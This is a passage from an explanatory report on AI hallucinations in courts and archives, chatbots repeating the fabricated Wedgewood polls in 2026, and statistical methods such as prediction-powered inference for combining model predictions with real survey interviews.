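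A failed search can also damage trust in the archive. Someone who believes a chatbot's detailed description of a wartime document may conclude that the archive is hiding it. The ICRC felt it necessary to explain that its staff's failure to find a reference doesn't mean it is withholding information.

Models can respond that they don't know, though they often fail to, and one with a search tool can indicate that the search returned no results. The ICRC therefore goes too far when it writes that generative AI tools always produce an answer and "cannot indicate that no information exists". The historian's newsletter mentioned earlier suggests that invented sources may already be less common than they were. Even so, an archivist can't tell from an email which model produced a reference, or whether the sender checked it.

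### How often it happens

These cases don't show how often people rely on false output. If 2,334 court decisions mention invented material, they could come from 3,000 bad filings that courts usually catch or from 30,000 that they usually miss. Charlotin's coverage is also best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by October, but the two countries differ too much in population, court records and counting rules for a direct comparison.

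People draw different conclusions from the same database. The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn described the problem as "metastasizing in size" in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), when the database had an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Both views are reasonable, because the total was growing quickly but was small compared with the number of documents courts receive.

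The problem may now be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by mid-November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Lawyers' use of AI seems to have increased over the same period. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings involve AI and fewer contain invented cases, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases has fallen faster than their number.

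However, the latest figures are probably too low. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, and adding the 712 cases from the end of 2025 gives 2,102, about 230 fewer than the full database had. Charlotin must have added most of those 230 later, as he learned of older decisions, and he will probably find more from recent months. The fall from the first quarter to the third was only 86 cases, so late additions could remove much of it.

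Reports with invented footnotes, like Deloitte's, are even harder to count, because nobody keeps a list of them and few readers check footnotes. Published cases also leave out people who were right to trust a model. A historian who finds a useful letter with a chatbot's help, for example, has no reason to report it to a database.

### Wedgewood's polls in chatbots' answers

For one kind of false claim, the number of errors can be compared with a known total of answers. During the 2026 midterm campaign, Innovating for the Public Good and the consulting firm Dewey Square Group asked seven AI and search services common voter questions about 63 races, collecting 151,872 answers between 24 July and 20 October. On 20 October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating its data and had "no history, formal credentials, or real data" behind most of its releases.

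The monitors searched the answers they already had and found Wedgewood's figures in 869 of them, about one in 175. The share must be higher among answers that quoted any poll, since many questions from voters have nothing to do with polls. Copilot repeated the figures most often (298 answers), followed by ChatGPT (258), Claude (147), Perplexity (79), ordinary Google Search (41), Google AI Mode (33) and Gemini (13). In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 such answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none that the monitors reviewed included any doubts about the firm.

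In this case the models repeated figures from websites that collect polls rather than inventing them, and 797 of the 869 answers cited at least one of eight such sites. A reader who followed the link would have found the number on a reputable page. This is harder to guard against than an invented court case, because the citation and the page were both real, but the figures didn't come from survey respondents.

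Human experts had accepted the polls as well. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) explain in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that before including the polls in their averages, they asked who ran the firm, confirmed that one of the two people named had worked in polling, and reviewed the firm's stated methods. The *New York Times* had included the firm's polls too. FiftyPlusOne exposed the fraud after Wedgewood sent it raw data on 15 October. It would be unfair to say that someone who believed a chatbot's answer before then was over-relying on AI in particular, because they were trusting the same sources as well-informed people who don't use chatbots.

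A chatbot's answer can still make such an error harder to notice. A polling average lists Wedgewood beside other firms, so a reader can see whether its results are unusual. When an answer quotes one figure as the latest survey, the reader has nothing to compare it with. Decision Desk HQ, one of the sites, deleted 17 Wedgewood polls after the admission, but people who had already read the answers received no correction. The published results stop at the day of the admission, so they don't show how quickly the chatbots dropped the figures.

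Wedgewood had also collected donations for crowd-funded polls, and that money is the clearest cost on record. There is no evidence of how many voters saw the figures in a chatbot's answer or changed their plans because of them.

### Median Strategies and older fakes

Invented polls also spread without chatbots. Besides its poll of the Wisconsin primary, Median Strategies published one that put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, nearly 12 points ahead of her challenger Nithya Raman. Axios reports that Bass cited it in a post as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum" and deleted the post after the poll turned out to be bogus. A 21-year-old recent graduate told the *Guardian* that he was behind the firm, which had described its work as a short-term social experiment.

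The main polling averages had left Median out. According to PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, the *New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne noted that the polls lacked basic information, such as who ran the firm, and Median didn't answer their questions. The same simple check didn't work on Wedgewood, which had supplied names and a description of its methods. PBS Wisconsin reports that poll-collecting accounts still shared Median's figures on social media, where Bass's and Hong's supporters could pass them on without visiting a polling average.

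Traugott, in *Reading the 2026 Polls*, blames this partly on how journalists cover campaigns. They want to report who is ahead and how the race has changed, so a new poll is news, especially close to an election. Large national newspapers often have a polling expert who can vet it, but local outlets usually don't. The same pressures apply to simulated polls and may help explain why Axios reported Aaru's figures in March without mentioning that they came from a simulation.

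In *A troubling trend of fake polls*, Morris (2026) warns that AI tools make it trivial to fabricate a poll's results and paperwork, and that anonymous betting on elections lets people profit from it. Even without such tools, a firm called Research 2000 faked a daily measure of Barack Obama's approval for the website Daily Kos for more than a year before anyone caught it. Traugott recalls that its releases came with full results, a section on methods and a sample questionnaire, although the firm had interviewed nobody.

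## When model output adds to human evidence

Generated answers can add information about a population when an analyst also has real answers from some of its members, because the analyst can compare the two to see how wrong the model is. A fabricated poll adds nothing to knowledge of the public because it includes no real answers for that comparison.

### Correcting predictions with interviews

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for making this correction. Suppose a pollster has interviewed 1,000 randomly chosen adults about a policy and also has census profiles of 100,000 others.

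1. The model predicts an answer for each of the 100,000 profiles. On average, it predicts 58% support.
2. The model also predicts the answers of the 1,000 people the pollster interviewed. On average, it predicts 57% support among them, but only 51% support the policy, so the predictions are 6 points too high.
3. The pollster subtracts 6 points from 58% and reports 52%.

In symbols, the estimate is

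$$\bar{f}_N + \left(\bar{Y} - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

where $\bar{f}_N$ is the average prediction for the $N$ profiles, $\bar{f}_n$ is the average prediction for the $n$ interviewees, and $\bar{Y}$ is the poll's own result. Here $N$ is 100,000 and $n$ is 1,000.

The model's bias cancels out. If every prediction had been 10 points higher, the correction would have been 10 points larger and the result would still have been 52%. The predictions help because a random sample never matches the population exactly. In the example, the model predicts slightly less support among the interviewees than among the profiles, which suggests that the sample has too few likely supporters. The method therefore raises the poll's 51% to 52%. Weighting a poll by education works in much the same way. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that their formula for an average is a version of the difference estimator, an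 older tool from survey sampling.

If the model gave everyone the same prediction, the result would be the poll's 51%. So even a model that predicts overall support perfectly adds nothing here unless it can also predict which people are more likely to support the policy.

### How much the predictions add

Adjusting the poll by the full difference between the two averages is often too much. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, $\lambda$, that depends on how good the predictions are:

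$$\bar{Y} - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_n - \bar{f}_N\right)$$

A weight of 0 gives the poll alone and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With the best weight and unlimited predictions, $n$ interviews are as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

interviews without a model, where $r$ is the correlation between people's predicted and real answers. Statisticians call this the effective sample size.

| Correlation | 1,000 interviews are worth | Margin of error |
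|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 3.0 points |
| 0.4 | 1,190 | 2.8 points |
| 0.6 | 1,563 | 2.5 points |
| 0.8 | 2,778 | 1.9 points |

The weight matters a great deal when predictions are poor. If the correlation is 0.2 and the predictions vary as much as the real answers do, the best weight is 0.2. At a weight of 1, the 1,000 interviews would be only as informative as 625 interviews without the model, so the pollster would do better to ignore the model.

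If the number of predictions is limited, $r^2$ in the formula becomes $r^2N/(n+N)$. The Public Sentiment Institute's poll, for example, added 114 AI agents to 373 people. At a correlation of 0.2, adding the agents would have made the 373 interviews as informative as about 377. The interviews would have been equivalent to the full 487 only if the model had predicted every person's answer perfectly.

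Most correlations researchers have measured are low. The digital twins that correlated at about 0.20 with their human originals would add 4% to a sample, and the predictions that Suchecki and Florès tested would add 7–9%.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured how much AI predictions add to a survey's effective sample size. They used 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from another large American survey, with more than 3 million census profiles for the predictions. They also tested conventional statistical models trained on survey answers. The table shows the average gain for estimates of means.

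| Source of predictions | Opinion questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier years | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Statistical model trained on the same survey | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

In the opinion survey of 3,544 people, the language model's predictions improved the estimates as much as about 100 extra interviews would have. The best statistical model's predictions improved them as much as about 270 would have. The gains were usually smaller for estimates of relationships between variables, such as the difference between men and women of the same age and education.

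Language models are more useful for a new question, when there are no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health correlated at 0.44 with the real ratings. A statistical model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and 0.46 after training on 1,000. The health question was one of the most predictable, however. Stronger language models would probably do better than the ones Wei and Zhu used, but there is a limit to how well age, job and income can predict anyone's opinions.

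Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply the same method to experiments, correcting the predictions against human participants' responses. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275 decisions. They also cite work on two large social surveys in which the gain was at most 14%.

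Broska and colleagues' method also helps researchers decide how to divide a budget between people and predictions. If an interview costs $5, predictions with a correlation of 0.2 save about $210 on a survey of 1,000 people, and those with a correlation of 0.6 save about $2,800. If preparing the profiles and running the model cost more than the savings, the researcher should interview more people instead.

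In a randomised experiment, a model's predictions can make the estimated effect more precise, even without a separate file of profiles. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a model's prediction of each participant's outcome to adjust for chance differences between the treated and untreated groups. Because treatment was assigned at random, the adjustment doesn't bias the estimate, even if the predictions are inaccurate.

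### What the correction cannot fix

The most important assumption is that the people who answered represent the target population. Suppose that 50% of the public supports a policy, but support is 55% among people who agree to interviews, even though their profiles look like everyone else's. The method will correct the model's predictions toward 55% and put a narrower interval around the wrong figure. Wei and Zhu acknowledge that the method doesn't remove this bias, so it can't make an opt-in poll equivalent to a probability poll.

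The profiles must also describe the same population in the same terms. If the interviewers asked about household income but the census file records personal income, the model may make different errors in the two sets of predictions, and those errors will no longer cancel.

The model must not have learned from the interviewees' own answers. If it had memorised them, its predictions would look perfect for those 1,000 people but could still be badly wrong for everyone else. Memorising an old published poll does no harm, because the new interviews reveal any resulting error. Leakage of published results is therefore a much smaller problem here than in tests of whether a model can predict opinion.

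Finally, the analyst needs enough interviews to estimate the correction for every group in the report. If a poll includes 20 farmers, its margin of error for farmers is about 22 points, and a model with a correlation of 0.2 reduces this to about 21.5. The analyst can't estimate a correction for a group that nobody interviewed.

Skipping the correction can be a serious mistake even when a model is accurate. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time. When the researchers used these labels in a regression as if they were human data, the result was biased by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model makes different errors for the groups the researcher is comparing.

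### How many respondents a model is worth

An analyst may have no human answers to a new question but have some to similar ones. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use the old questions to decide how much to trust the model on the new one. They simulate answers to each old question and compute intervals from more and more of them. As the number of simulated answers grows, the intervals shrink around the model's average and start to miss the human result. They find the largest number at which the intervals still contain the human result often enough, then adjust it to estimate how many human respondents the model is equivalent to.

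On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o's answers were worth about as much as those of 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of 13 points. When the models simulated pupils answering 412 school maths questions, none was worth more than about 20 pupils. GPT-4o may have seen some of Pew's published results in training, which would inflate the figure of 58. Bang and colleagues, who used a different definition of a model's worth, found that no model was worth more than 49 people on polls conducted after its training.

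A model worth 58 people would add little to a poll of 1,000, but it could roughly double the information in a poll of 50. To combine the two, the pollster must assume that the model's errors on the new question resemble its errors on the old ones. If the new question is one that the model gets badly wrong, the combined estimate could be worse than the 50 interviews alone. Prediction-powered inference avoids this risk by measuring the error on the new question, but at a correlation of 0.2 it makes 50 interviews worth only 52.

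### Models trained on survey answers

The General Social Survey has run since 1972, but it has asked most of its questions only once or twice. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 of the survey's questions to estimate the results for years when a question wasn't asked.

Kim and Lee used a small language model, Alpaca-7B, to convert the wording of each question into a list of numbers, rather than asking a chatbot to play each respondent. A second network learned similar lists for each respondent and each year from the survey data, then combined the three lists to predict whether that person would agree. They weighted these predictions to represent the population. To test the method, they hid some of the real answers during training and compared them with the predictions.

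| What Kim and Lee hid | Estimates within 5 points of the real result |
|---|---|
| Some people's answers to a question | 91.9% |
| Everyone's answers to a question in one year | 73.6% |
| Everyone's answers to a question in every year | 17.5% |

The method is therefore good at filling gaps between human answers to a question but poor at replacing them. Even to estimate answers for a year when the question wasn't asked, it needs people who answered other questions that year, so it can't extend the survey back to 1850.

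Kim and Lee also compared their estimates with other organisations' polls from years when the General Social Survey hadn't asked the question. The average difference was 12.0 points. In years when the survey had asked the question, its real results differed from the other polls by an average of 11.2 points. The estimates were nearly as close to the other polls as real answers were, although that is a loose standard. The survey asked about same-sex marriage in this form only from 2006 to 2018, but the estimates followed other polls back to 1992. Kim and Lee found no polls to check the estimates against for the two decades before that.

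For questions with several known results, a simple trend line works about as well as Kim and Lee's model. The best trend line had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the model. But a trend line needs at least two years of results, and 60% of the questions had only one. The model's predictions were less accurate for racial minorities, political independents and people with less education or income. Training text already represents some of these groups poorly.

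### Pretesting questions and choosing hypotheses

Uncorrected simulations can still be useful if real people answer the questions before anyone relies on the results. In *AI Simulations of Audience Attitudes and Policy Preferences*, Wihbey and D'Alonzo review the research on silicon sampling and recommend it for preliminary work such as refining surveys, with human samples as the standard for the data. For example, researchers might use a model to spot that "Do you support lower taxes and better schools?" asks two questions at once. The Baltimore study showed that a model can also help identify questions that nearly everyone will answer the same way.

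In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) suggest using simulated pilot experiments to find the materials most likely to have an effect. This saves money if the simulation ranks the options well, but the statistical significance of a simulated effect deserves little weight. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 psychology and management experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures held for the same model, that model would be about as likely to produce a significant effect when the human study had found none as when the study had found one.

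Stanford (2025) also lists estimating the best sample size as a possible use. This is one of the riskier uses, because simulated effects are often too large and simulated answers too uniform. The sample a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is meant to detect. If a model predicts an effect twice its real size, as GPT-4 did in the 70 American experiments, a researcher who needs 1,000 people will plan for only 250.

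Simulated screening can also leave mistakes undetected. If a campaign has 50 possible messages and tests only the five that a model ranks highest, it will find out if any of those five are bad, but not if the best message was ranked thirtieth. Testing a few low-ranked messages as well would give some idea of how often the model ranks good messages too low.

### Finding and counting historical documents

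Documents are the evidence for claims about the past, as interviews are in a poll. A historian can use a model to find a document, but should then read the document and cite it. If the historian finds none, the model's answer is only a lead. Recording how the search worked still helps readers judge what it might have missed.

Prediction-powered inference can correct a model's estimates about a large collection. Suppose a model labels 18% of 50,000 letters from the 1650s as fearful. Historians then read a random 500 of them and find fear in 20%, while the model found it in 17% of the same letters. Adding the three-point difference to the model's 18% gives a corrected estimate of 21%. The method assumes that the letters historians read are representative, which is easier to satisfy here than in a poll, where people can refuse to take part. But a model's errors can vary with period and language,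 so historians need a separate sample for each group they compare. The estimate also describes only the letters in the collection.

### Policies on use and disclosure

Gallup, Pew and FiftyPlusOne all keep simulated answers out of their published figures for public opinion, but they differ on other uses.

Gallup is testing simulated respondents with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers who built digital twins from two-hour interviews. About 1,000 members of Gallup's probability panel have given in-depth interviews for the project. Marlar and Ritter write in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that early results were close enough to real answers to justify more work, but they give no error figures. Deane (2026) sets a stricter rule on simulation in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, but allows AI in other parts of the research.

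| Organisation | Simulated answers | Other uses and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Not in published population estimates or in place of people in tracking research | Sees potential in pretesting and developing hypotheses; promises never to present simulated answers as human ones |
| Pew | Does not create or model synthetic opinion | Uses AI for tasks such as sorting written answers into categories; describes any meaningful use in the report's methodology |
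| FiftyPlusOne | Not in its polling averages, even when mixed with interviews | The policy covers which polls enter the averages |

Gallup also sees potential in modelling hard-to-reach groups. This use is harder to justify than pretesting, because models often make their largest errors on small groups and there are few interviews to correct those errors.

FiftyPlusOne's rule appears to exclude even a poll that correctly combines people's answers with model predictions, which would not have the false precision that Morris objects to. But excluding such polls loses little while the gains from adding predictions are only a few per cent, and it saves FiftyPlusOne from checking every pollster's correction.

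Professional bodies set standards for a much wider range of firms. Under AAPOR's code, researchers should disclose their question wording, how they selected respondents and how many took part. Heartland Forward's summary sheet would have fallen short of the code on question wording and the number of respondents even if Aaru had interviewed real people. ESOMAR, an international association for market research, has published a list of questions for buyers to ask companies that sell AI-based research. Such codes bind only those who agree to follow them, so a client may have to write the same requirements into a contract.

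Wei and Zhu suggest that analysts report the survey-only result alongside the one that includes model predictions, so readers can see how much the predictions changed the estimate and how much precision they added. Pollsters should also report the number of people interviewed separately from the number simulated, since a combined total of 487 could include 373 interviews or none.
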